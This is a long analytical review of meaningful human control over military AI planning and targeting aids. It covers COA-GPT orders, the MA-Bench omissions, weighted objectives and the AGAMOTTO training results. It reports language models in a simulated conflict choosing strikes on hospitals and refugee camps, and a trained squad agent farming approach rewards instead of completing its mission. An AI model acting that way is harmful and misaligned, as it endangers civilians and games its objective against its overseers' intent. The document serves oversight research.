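Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that faster software gives people more time, even in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. If AI reported an attack four minutes sooner but the staff needed six extra minutes to verify the report, the leader would have two minutes less to decide. In that case the missile causes the shortage of time, but superiors can also cause one by setting too fast a pace for review, which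 they can fix by allowing more time.

**Authority.** Human control lies with whoever has the authority to stop an attack. Armies depend on obedience, and a gunner may have no right to refuse a lawful order, but the artillery is still under human control because the commander could have withheld the order. This matters when a headquarters presents its reviewers as the human control but discourages them from refusing. Amoroso and colleagues point out that reviewers already have an incentive to accept recommendations, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides the software takes the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software.

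**Effect.** The best objection to premise 5 comes from Fischer and Ravizza's own theory, in which people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have brought about the alternative. An officer who studies a file and approves the strike for good reasons is responsible for the approval, even if a colleague would have approved it anyway. The objection is right about responsibility, but being responsible for an approval is different from controlling the outcome. Suppose a headquarters sends each refused target to another officer, who approves 90 percent of such targets. The first officer's refusal then prevents only one strike in ten, or one in a hundred if targets refused twice go to a third officer who approves at the same rate. A second review does no harm if the next officer seriously considers the first officer's reasons.

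That leaves step 6. A conscientious officer can still lack the facts and time needed to judge a strike, though a defender of approval might say that no such officer would approve one under these conditions. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), a paper about road vehicles, calls the military practice of requiring an operator "in the kill chain" too loose because operators often lack knowledge and time, and the way a system presents information can bias them.

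### Other accounts of control

Ekelhof looks for control in the whole targeting process rather than only in the final approval. Each decision by a person or a piece of software limits the later ones. When software labels a figure "combatant", for example, it narrows what the officer will consider. She cites research on American drone strikes which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire process, including planning and training, and not only on the aircraft. She also thinks software could increase human control if it gave people a better understanding of the battlefield. Spreading control over many people creates more chances to catch a mistake, but each person may also assume that someone else has checked the details.

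Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Roorda considers NATO's targeting procedures enough to preserve human control, while O'Connell and Asaro insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

Amoroso and colleagues propose "extended" meaningful human control for decision support, adapted from a position paper on autonomous weapons by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In their version, people must be able to assess whether the software's perceptions are true, form considered judgements about its recommendations, estimate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its information and advice. The reviewer serves mainly as a fail-safe. This can work because people and neural networks make different mistakes. For example, researchers have built images that fool a network but would not fool a person. Reviewers lose this advantage if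 they see only the software's summary.

To make meaningful human control possible, Amoroso and colleagues want interfaces that slow users down at high-stakes decisions and warn them when over-reliance is likely. They also want a clear division of duties along the chain of command, and training that teaches users to be sceptical and to guard against accepting advice only when it confirms what they already believed. A headquarters that receives hundreds of recommendations a day could probably meet this standard only by handling fewer. Amoroso and colleagues would welcome that, because they think law and ethics now require resisting the military push for speed.

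Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think "control" is the wrong goal because it is a limiting concept that assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. In Australian doctrine, command covers responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is the narrower task of ensuring that orders are carried out. Many Western forces also teach mission command, in which the commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this model to machines.

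The mission command model fits a commander with a fleet of robots better than an analyst with a target list, because the analyst commands nobody. It also depends on subordinates who understand an order's purpose well enough to adapt when the situation changes. Hepworth and colleagues do not claim that machines can fully do this. For several principles of mission command, they answer both yes and no to whether a machine can meet them.

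Wood criticises the demand for control over each individual attack as a "ban in disguise", because no weapon that selects its own targets could meet it, including anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. He thinks people can exercise control beforehand by limiting where and when a weapon operates and what it may attack. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one map square destroyed and launches a weapon that can do that, the weapon extends the soldier's will. The soldier could launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on tractors that it might mistake for tanks.

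Wood also rejects the tracking condition, because international law has never required a weapon to respond to moral reasons. A person who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, he argues, but uses it with criminal negligence. This criticism is fair where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that autonomous weapons themselves cannot follow the reasoning the law requires. It is weaker against their general definition, which counts the people who choose where and when to use the weapon as part of the system. Roff's broad reading of human control also allows the limits that Wood recommends.

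Wood is more worried about decision support than about autonomous weapons. He argues that whoever launches a weapon must think about targets and bystanders beforehand, whereas a decision-support program gives its answer first, which encourages people to hand over their judgement. He calls such programs "will-offloading", though he grants that design and training can prevent the problem. The contrast depends on habits as much as on technology, because a crew can launch a weapon with last week's settings and no thought, and analysts can write down their own assessment before they open the program's.

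The United States avoids the word "control". Its directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let the people in charge of a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use. "Appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation but sets no minimum, and "judgment" does not suggest direct manual control. The directive also calls for systems that trained operators can readily understand, with visible status and clear procedures for switching them on and off. The dispute may be smaller than the vocabulary suggests, since *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), an ICRC blog post by Ekelhof, found that the specifications behind the rival phrases are largely similar. By 2025 the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons had adopted a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

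### From definition to design and testing

Engineers need a form of human control that they can build and measure. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2024), by Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues, proposes methods that make control an explicit goal at every stage, from analysing the task to evaluating the result. The methods cover the whole team of people, machines and procedures, and they count decisions people make before a mission, as well as during it, as part of human control. Designers compare options using team design patterns, which are standard descriptions of how people and machines divide the work. The paper applies some of the methods to a military search-and-rescue task with soldiers and robots, so the approach still needs testing in targeting.

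For target review, designers might compare two patterns: in the first, the analyst sees the recommendation before making a judgement, and in the second, the analyst must record a judgement before seeing it. Testers could plant 20 files with a decisive flaw among 200 and measure s and g for each pattern. If the team using the first pattern stops 8 of the 20 and the team using the second stops 15, s rises from 40 to 75 percent. Testers would also have to check that the second team had not just refused more files of every kind, which would lower g. To test tracing, they could ask each participant separately who is responsible for checking for clinics. If the answers differ, the team has a problem that testers would not find in its record of approvals.

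### What a person must be able to inspect

The accounts lead to different demands for inspection, and some of them concern people and procedures rather than software.

| Account | What someone must be able to inspect |
|---|---|
| Article 36 | Information about the target and its surroundings, for each attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | The same information, plus test results and operator training |
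| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracking | How the system's output changes when a morally relevant fact changes |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing | Who understands the system and which duties they have accepted |
| Ekelhof | What each stage of targeting passed on, labelled or left out |
| Amoroso and colleagues | The evidence behind the software's perceptions, and the likely effects of following its advice |
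| Hepworth and colleagues | The purpose and limits given to the machine, and its progress within them |
| Wood | The system's known weaknesses and all its settings, before use |
| US directive | The system's status and the procedures for starting and stopping it |

None of these accounts explicitly requires anyone to examine a neural network's internal activity. Tracking comes closest, because it concerns situations that have not occurred. Testers can explore such situations by changing a fact and watching the output, but only for the facts they think of changing. Someone who tested the animal classifier only with wolves in snow and huskies on grass would have found no fault in it. To discover the problem, the tester would have had to think of testing a husky in snow, or find out what the network was detecting.

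## What readable command outputs show and what they leave out

Testing the wolf classifier on new photographs and finding out what its network detects are different kinds of inspection. A demand that a military system be "transparent" therefore remains vague until someone specifies which of five possible parts of the system people should be able to examine.

| What one inspects | The question | Example: an order to attack a vehicle |
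|---|---|---|
| Output | What does the system propose? | "Tank platoon 3 attacks the vehicle at the crossroads" |
| Evidence | What information does the proposal rest on, and where did it come from? | A drone image from 04:10 and the label "rocket launcher" |
| Objective | What makes one proposal better than another? | Points for destroyed launchers, minus points for lost tanks |
| Constraints | What can the system not propose? | Any attack within 500 metres of a listed hospital |
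| Internal computation | How does the system get from its input to its proposal? | The network activity that turned image and map into this order |

Access to one of the five doesn't bring access to the others. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, studied software that assigns interceptor missiles to incoming targets. Conventional programs score every pairing of missile and target by a weighted sum of distance, relative speed, threat level and importance to the mission, then look for the assignment with the lowest total. Anyone can read the four weights. Autenrieb and Ostermann think such weights suit one scenario and fail in the next, so they gave the same data to a large language model and had it return the pairings without any weights. They call the result interpretable. The list of pairings is as readable as before, but there is no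 longer an explicit objective to inspect.

### COA-GPT

A command output is a proposal that software writes as orders a person can read. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army Research Laboratory, presents a planner that produces a whole course of action in this form. The planner ran on old GPT-4 models, so its scores are long outdated, but it remains a convenient system for studying how useful readable orders are.

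The language model first receives standing instructions to act as a commander's assistant, give every friendly unit one order and use only two types of order. The instructions include short excerpts from doctrine on forms of manoeuvre, such as flank attack and infiltration. The user then supplies the mission, the coordinates of four bridges and a list of each unit's number, type, side and position. In the experiments, the mission was to cross a river from west to east, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. One version of COA-GPT also receives a satellite image with the units marked on it.

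Within seconds, the model returns a named plan, a short description of the strategy, and the orders. An `attack_move_unit` order sends a unit to a point on the map and tells it to engage any hostile unit it meets on the way, while an `engage_target_unit` order sends it against one particular hostile unit. The commander sees the plan as a sketch map, with blue arrows for movements and red arrows for attacks, and can ask for changes in ordinary language.

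Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in TigerClaw, a battle in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The friendly side has 16 units, nine of them tanks, and the enemy has 17. The enemy's ground units take up fixed positions at the main crossings and fire when attackers come within range, and its one aviation unit flies a fixed patrol. The laboratory had already used this battle to train reinforcement-learning commanders. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021), which describes that work, cites research that found real command tasks very different from games, mostly because games have fixed rules that AI agents learn to exploit.

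To keep the comparison fair, every plan received the same two rounds of human feedback. The first instruction to COA-GPT was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout to one of the bridges, and to split everything else except the aviation into two groups to advance on the enemy's two artillery units. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. For every variant, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and simulated each ten times.

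Even without feedback, the text-only version had a higher average score than every earlier AI method, including the one that Waytowich and colleagues described in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (2022), which had trained in 112,000 simulated battles. The version with the image merely matched the earlier methods until it received feedback. Feedback raised the scores and made them vary less. The best version came within 3.4 percent of the average score of a human expert, who played the battle 15 times with mouse and keyboard.

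All versions of COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did, while destroying about as many enemy units. The expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this is because COA-GPT gives each unit a single order, which stands until the fight ends or someone issues a new plan. The expert and the reinforcement-learning programs could give new orders throughout the battle. If they are right, the feature that makes the plan readable, 16 short orders on one map, also increases losses. A program that constantly corrects every unit may lose fewer, but it gives the commander no plan to approve.

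Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army uses COA-GPT as his main case in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025). He warns planners against trusting metrics too much, citing the body counts of the Vietnam War, when units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors. His warning also applies to TigerClaw, although nobody exaggerated results there, because a planning system can lose more of its own force than its rivals do and still score higher.

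The experiment is also weaker evidence about human review than it may appear. Goecks and Waytowich set the feedback messages in advance, so the higher scores show that two pieces of tactical advice helped, not that a reviewer who reads a plan will find its flaws. The simulation ran only after the human evaluators had given final approval, so they approved each plan without knowing its expected losses. Running the simulation before final approval would be an easy improvement.

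### One order under review

Here is an order in COA-GPT's format, made up from two units that Goecks and Waytowich give as examples:

`engage_target_unit(4298113025, 4294967297, 99, 143)`

The first number belongs to a friendly tank unit at point (12, 203), west of the river. The second belongs to hostile mechanised infantry at point (99, 143), east of it. With the unit list, the map and the rest of the plan, a reviewer can check

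- the unit: it exists, it is friendly and it has no other order
- the target: the list has it as hostile
- the place: the coordinates match the target's listed position
- feasibility: the tanks must cross a bridge, and measured in straight lines the way over Bridge Bear is about 113 map units long, against 126 over Bridge Wolf and 141 over Bridge Lion
- conflict with other orders: half the force may be heading for the same bridge, or the higher headquarters may have closed it to tanks.

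Such checks catch real mistakes. In the sample plan in COA-GPT's instructions, the order for an aviation unit carries the number of an infantry unit, so the infantry would receive two orders and the aircraft none. The sample also uses an order type that isn't one of the two permitted. A careful reader can spot both errors, and a few lines of code could check every plan for them.

A reviewer cannot answer other questions from the order alone. The most serious is whether the target is what the list calls it. In TigerClaw the game supplies the labels, so they are always correct, and the experiment could not show how the planner handles misidentified targets. In a war, an analyst or a classifier supplies the label. If either mistakes a bus for an infantry carrier, the planner will write an order to attack the bus that is as clear as an order to attack a real carrier.

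The reviewer also cannot tell which options the software discarded. COA-GPT can offer several plans, but the experimenters asked it for only one. A complete list of rejected plans may not exist, since a language model can write one plan without first writing out the alternatives. The order also does not show why the software chose this plan. The description of the strategy contains reasons, but they may not be the model's real ones.

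An `attack_move_unit` order leaves out still more because it names a destination but no target. If COA-GPT follows the second feedback message, at least 13 of the 16 units receive this order. For most of the force, the commander then approves only destinations, and the units fight any hostile forces they meet on the way. The plan is no harder to read than one with 16 named targets, but the commander learns much less from it about who will be attacked.

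Approval of the tank order, like the single approval for the drones in the wood, can go out of date while the order runs, for instance if the infantry drives into a village. An expiry time or a condition such as "stop if the target moves more than 500 metres" would help, and either would be as readable as the rest of the order.

### What is missing from a plan

Readers notice a wrong statement more easily than a missing one. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) measured how much current language models leave out when they write a mission analysis, the document in which a staff defines its problem before it develops courses of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents and a checklist. The 1,257 checklist items state what a sound analysis should contain and some mistakes it should avoid. Another language model graded the analyses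 against the checklists.

The best of twenty models got 62 percent of the items right. In the main comparison, models supplied 58 percent of the required points when a single document stated the point outright, 49 percent when the models had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when they had to infer a judgement that appeared in no document. They did worst at working out what information the commander would still need before deciding. About 60 percent of the missed points were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 percent involved incorrect or unsupported content. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, and the model wrote "willing regional partners", which is accurate but too vague to plan from.

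These results do not show that models are worse than people, because no human staff wrote an analysis for comparison. The grading is also uncertain, since four experienced planners who graded the same sample split two against two on 26 of 190 verdicts. Besides the omissions, the analyses contained three to five of the listed mistakes on average, such as treating an unconfirmed report as a fact. The pattern is still a problem for anyone who relies on reading, because an officer who checks a document sentence by sentence finds only errors in the sentences that are there. To find what is missing, the officer needs an independent list of what the document should contain, and has to write much of that list before seeing the machine's version.

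Comparing independent human and AI analyses can reveal gaps in both. An account of AI-assisted wargaming in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an AI output that exposed a hidden assumption in the human staff's analysis and led the staff to consider all its available assets.

### Faster plans and a cleverer enemy

COA-GPT has since become a testbed for experiments with soldiers. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), it was used in the Army's largest experimental exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders can now show what they want by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory says the software could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its announcement includes no measurements of plan quality.

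In *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, Freedberg quotes a general on an Air Force experiment called DASH-2. The general said that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the AI plans would have worked. At that speed, checking the plans takes longer than producing them. If an officer needs five minutes to test one plan for feasibility, ten plans take fifty minutes.

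Some developers check plans partly by simulation. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner that tests its plans against a simulated adversary, because language models reason poorly about the effects of actions and so cannot reliably judge a plan from its text. It reports 19.4 percent better mission success and 41.7 percent lower cost than a language model that writes a plan in one step. Those gains were measured in simulation, so they depend on how well the simulated adversary resembles a real one.

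In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) studied the enemy's reply to a friendly plan. They generated 50 artificial scenarios, kept the friendly plan in each one fixed and varied how the opponent chose its plan. When the opponent used the first plan it drew, the friendly side won 92 percent of the simulated battles. When the opponent drew eight plans and used the one with the highest quality score, the friendly side won 82 percent. The friendly plans were the same in both cases, so nobody could have discovered the difference by reading them.

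This is a small demonstration. The plans came from simple random sampling, not a language model, and the opponent chose the plan that scored best in general, without looking for the weak point in the plan it faced, as a real enemy would. Some of the fall was also inevitable, because a plan's quality score feeds into the simulated combat power of the side that uses it. TigerClaw's defenders, with their fixed positions and patrol, could not look for a weak point either, and Goecks and Waytowich list a more capable opponent among their next steps.

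### Two policies with the same record

Suppose a staff has read 200 recommendations from the same software and found all of them sound. According to the underdetermination argument, they still don't know how the software behaves, because more than one policy fits what they have seen.

Suppose policy A recommends against a strike when civilians are near the target, and policy B recommends against a strike when many mobile phones are active near the target. In all 200 cases the staff inspected, the phone network was working, and wherever there were civilians there were phones, so A and B would have given the same answers. If the network then fails while civilians are sheltering next to a target, no phones are active, and B recommends the strike while A still recommends against it. The staff therefore cannot tell from the record of outputs which policy they have.

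Adding cases rules out some policies, but many can still fit the record. If ten yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. After 200 different situations have been recorded, 824 are not in the record, and with two possible answers for each, 2⁸²⁴ policies fit. Nearly all of these are absurd, and no training procedure would be likely to produce them. Policy B is plausible, however, because phones are a good sign that people are present.

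A human officer's past decisions don't logically determine the next one either, yet armies trust officers with good records. But a commander can ask an officer to explain a decision, and has reason to expect that another human being who spares civilians is thinking of the civilians rather than of their phones. There is much less reason to expect this of a neural network.

Auditors can measure how often a policy goes wrong without identifying the policy. Readable outputs make this practical, because a program can check thousands of orders and count those that break a stated rule. If the true rate of bad recommendations is p, the chance that n independent cases all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 300 clean cases, auditors can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. This holds only if the cases resemble those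 that will arise in use, so an audit done while the phone network is running gives no such assurance for when the network fails.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) carried out an audit of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, which are now several generations old. In each run, six copies of one model played six invented countries in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran each model ten times in each of three regions, for 90 runs in total.

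| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |

The only statistically reliable difference between models in the number of civilian strikes was between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, and there was none for dual-use strikes. Drinkall also gave each type of civilian and dual-use strike a harm score based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average score per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

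Someone who read only a few orders would probably have missed all this. If every country used all its actions, a run contained 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so Gemini-2.5 chose a civilian target about once in 280 actions. Even a reviewer who studied ten complete runs would have had about a 16 percent chance, (5/6)¹⁰, of seeing no civilian strike. Anyone who stopped after the fourth turn would also have underestimated the harm. Drinkall's audit found these patterns without access to the models' internal workings, and buyers should have this kind of information when choosing between models.

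The percentages themselves don't apply to a real headquarters. Drinkall points out that half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and that there is no human baseline. The models were also playing governments rather than advising a staff. The audit shows what the models chose but not why, a question Drinkall leaves to future work. The harm may have risen because the models imitated the escalating violence they had just read about, or because they were running out of milder options. These explanations would call for different remedies, and they can't be told apart by counting strikes.

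### Provenance records and logs

When a target is doubtful, the reviewer has to check the evidence behind the order. A provenance record shows where a piece of information came from and what people or programs did to it. For the tank order, it would lead from the order to the unit list, then to the report that put the infantry on the list, and then to the image behind the report. It would also give the image's time and sensor, the version of the classifier that labelled it, and the analyst who confirmed the label. A log lists what a system did and when. For the same order, it would contain the instructions given to the model, every plan it generated, every change a person requested, and who approved the result and when.

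With such records a reviewer can answer questions that the order leaves open, such as how old the evidence is. If the image dates from 04:10 and the order from 05:00, a vehicle that drives at 30 kilometres an hour could be 25 kilometres away. The reviewer can also check whether the sources are independent, which is impossible on a screen that shows only "three sources". Suppose three reports all identify the target as hostile, and each kind of report is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three summarise the same drone image, the chance is still one in ten.

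MA-Bench provides a good working example of such records, although it is a test and not a system used in a headquarters. Each document has a hash, a short code computed from its contents that in practice changes if anyone alters even one character. Before grading begins, the program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the stored ones and writes hashes to the log, so anyone can tie a score to the exact documents behind it. For every item that an analysis fails, the grading model must quote evidence and give a reason, so a sceptic can examine the verdict and dispute it.

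A hash proves that an image has not been altered since it was stored, but even a flawless record may contain a mistaken label, so the reviewer still needs somebody who can tell whether the vehicle in the image is a rocket launcher. Full records also take time to read, and an officer with thirty seconds per target won't open them. At that pace, they mainly help investigators after an attack, unless the software displays the decisive items, such as the age of the image and the number of independent sources, next to the order.

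Logs can expose faults in the software as well as in its advice. Vidra and colleagues' program had a setting that was supposed to describe a scenario in a way that favoured one side. When they tested its effect on the plans, the difference was exactly zero. Because they had stored the settings, the generated plans and the scores separately, they could see that the program saved the setting and then never used it. A user who had only the final scores might have concluded that slanted descriptions don't influence the planner.

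## Adjustable objectives and what changing them does

A commander who dislikes the planning software's recommendations can correct them one at a time or change the objective behind them. Developers can offer the objective as a setting, such as a slider for how much risk to accept. The slider is easy to read and move, but whether the plans then change as the commander intended depends on how the software turns aims into a score and what it learned from that score in training.

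### From aims to a score

The usual score is a weighted sum. Designers list the goals, choose a measure for each, and multiply each measure by an objective weight, a number that sets how much that goal counts:

score = w₁ × measure₁ + w₂ × measure₂ + …

In the earlier patrol example, the weights were 10 for reaching the crossing, −1 for each hour and −20 for being spotted. If a commander in a hurry halves the penalty for being spotted to 10, the best route becomes the ridge, which scores 10 − 2 − (0.30 × 10) = 5, while the valley scores 10 − 5 − (0.05 × 10) = 4.5.

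The two routes tie at a penalty of 12, so raising the penalty from 20 to 200 doesn't change the route, but lowering it from 13 to 11 does. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an operator who wants twice the power output can't get it just by doubling the weight on output. Engineers usually adjust the weights until the system's behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this "semi-blind" because it leaves most weightings unexamined. They cite two studies of a program that controls a clutch. The first used a single score and got acceptable results, and the second compared several scoring formulas and found better policies.

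### Retraining, or weights as an input

Changing an objective weight doesn't change a network that has already been trained, because the score is used only during training. If an officer lowers the penalty for being spotted from 20 to 10 in the settings file, a patrol program trained with 20 will still choose the valley until somebody retrains it. Retraining can take hours even for a single squad.

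Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the goals separate. One method is to feed the objective weights to the network as an input, alongside the map and the unit positions. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes such a network, which separately estimates how well each action will serve each goal. During training, it learns from each recorded experience under both the current set of weights and a random earlier set, so that it does not become good at the current set only. When a user later changes the weights, the recommended action can change at once.

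Another method predicts the measures first and applies the weights afterwards. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) uses it to rate football players' movements. Raising one of its three weights from 0.2 to 1.0 after training changed the highest-rated movement in one situation from backward-right to forward-right. The paper calls this a sensitivity analysis rather than a re-estimated model because the predictions still come from the original training. Similarly, if the 30 percent chance of being spotted on the ridge comes from patrols that moved carefully, it may be too low for a patrol in a hurry.

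A policy that takes weights as an input also has to learn good behaviour for every setting of those weights. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for such policies, includes cases in which the policy settled on a few locally good solutions and missed parts of the range. Goals that rarely produced a reward were also hard to learn alongside the others. Avoiding civilian harm could be such a goal if the simulation seldom places civilians near a target. Changing its weight might then have little effect on the plans.

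### A plan that no weight selects

Even a perfectly trained planner can be unable to recommend a reasonable plan. Suppose a staff has three plans, each with a military gain on an agreed scale and an expected number of civilian deaths. Each plan's score is its gain minus w times its expected deaths, where w is the weight given to those deaths.

| Plan | Gain | Expected deaths | Score at w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
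|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.5 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B never comes first. It beats A only if 6 − 3.5w > 10 − 6w, which requires w > 1.6. It beats C only if 6 − 3.5w > 4, which requires w to be less than about 0.57. No value of w meets both conditions. Yet neither A nor C is better than B on both counts, since A kills more civilians and C gains less.

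Hayes and colleagues distinguish the Pareto front, which contains every option that no other option matches or beats on all goals, from the convex hull, which contains only the options that some weighted sum would select. B is on the front but not on the hull, because tossing a coin between A and C would give an average gain of 7 and an average of 3 deaths, which is better than B on both counts. Under any weighted sum, the coin toss's score is the average of A's and C's scores, so at least one of them must score higher than B.

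This doesn't mean that the commander should toss a coin, because in a single operation the toss would lead to plan A or plan C, never to the average of the two. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and that a reservoir operator should reject any policy that might drain the lake onto a town.

Staff who move the slider from one end to the other will see plan A until w reaches 1 and plan C from then on. They may conclude that they must choose between six expected deaths and a gain of only 4. The program has excluded B as completely as a cut-off score would, but in this case the software has no rule to list next to the missing plan.

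Other formulas do select B. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the Chebyshev score, which measures how far a plan falls short of an ideal point on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by its weight and keeps only the largest. The plan with the lowest result wins. With an ideal of 10 gain and 0 deaths, and weights of 1,

- A: the larger of 0 and 6 is 6
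- B: the larger of 4 and 3.5 is 4
- C: the larger of 6 and 0 is 6

A threshold also works. A rule to take the largest gain with no more than 4 expected deaths excludes A and selects B over C. Such a threshold applies to a predicted outcome, unlike a hard limit that removes actions from the system's choices.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends the Chebyshev score because weighted sums can miss good options when the policy may not choose at random. But non-linear formulas like this one are harder to train with, because many training methods rely on adding up rewards step by step. In the experiments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the Chebyshev score found many solutions that the weighted sum missed, but it failed to find some and lost others during learning. A method that stores many options at once found most of them. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective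 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several non-linear formulas with a common training algorithm. One, which approximates the maximum over the goals, caused updates far larger than the algorithm is designed to allow.

Thresholds can also lead to poor choices when outcomes are partly random. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows a program with a threshold settling on a policy even though a better one, which was on average at least as good on every goal, was available.

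An expected number also does not show how the harm is distributed. An expectation of 3.5 deaths can mean an equal chance of three or four deaths, or a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of 35. A weighted sum gives both the same score. If the formula penalised the square of the number of deaths, the average penalty would be 12.5 in the first case and 122.5 in the second. Hayes and colleagues therefore advise designers to decide whether what matters is the average over many operations or the result of each one. It is hard to see why a commander considering a strike on a particular building would care only about the average.

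### AGAMOTTO

All these calculations assume that the software finds the plan with the highest score. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) reports on a planner that had to learn from a reward table in the time a small unit has for planning. Corbett works at the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, and his prototype is meant to let a small-unit leader simulate a plan or have software generate one.

In the test, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of the same size in a simulation of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. Both sides had only small arms. The learning program received the coordinates of its own position and of the objective, and earned or lost points as follows.

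| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy unit destroyed (ends the episode as a success) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (ends the episode as a failure) | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Each decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Each collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
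| 5,000 steps reached (ends the episode) | 0 |

Corbett used an ordinary desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, priced at about $4,000 to $5,000, because a unit in the field could plausibly have one. He set a limit of six hours, roughly the planning time of a squad or platoon. Early attempts took more than eight hours, but all five variants finished in less than four when the simulation ran at 50 times normal speed.

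The baseline included a curiosity bonus, an extra reward during training for reaching unfamiliar situations. Each of the other variants changed one thing.

| Variant | Average reward, last half of episodes | Minutes | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 228.9 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 155.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller learning steps | 1.77 | 209.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
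| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 211.6 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual soldiers | 2.04 | 211.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The baseline's mission was to destroy the enemy, but it earned 7.75 points per episode without killing anyone. Based on the reward table, these points probably came from the approach bonus. If the squad makes one decision per step, this bonus can reach 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points. Destroying the enemy unit earns only 5 points, or 9.5 including 0.45 for each of ten soldiers.

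The variant without curiosity is the clearest case. It had no kills, and the only other way to earn points in the table is to approach the enemy. To average 8.20, the squad must have collected the approach bonus at least 8.20 / 0.002 = 4,100 times per episode. Walking back and forth would also earn points, because a step closer and a step back together earn 0.0012, but only 3 points over 5,000 steps. The squad must have spent most of its time approaching an enemy it never fought.

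This explanation is an inference from the table. Corbett instead thinks the training very likely converged too early on a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves even though a very different behaviour would score higher. The two explanations are compatible. A squad that approached for 2,000 steps and then destroyed the enemy without losses would earn 4 + 9.5 = 13.5 points, so avoiding the fight was not the best policy even under this table. But avoiding it earned about 8 points at no risk, while an untrained squad that attacks will probably lose soldiers and points.

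The learning method also discounts later rewards by 1 percent per step. A reward of 5 points that is 1,000 steps away counts as 5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0002, which is about a tenth of one immediate approach bonus. From a distance, the fight therefore counted for almost nothing. Close to the enemy, it would have counted for far more than further approach bonuses, but the program could learn this only by winning some fights.

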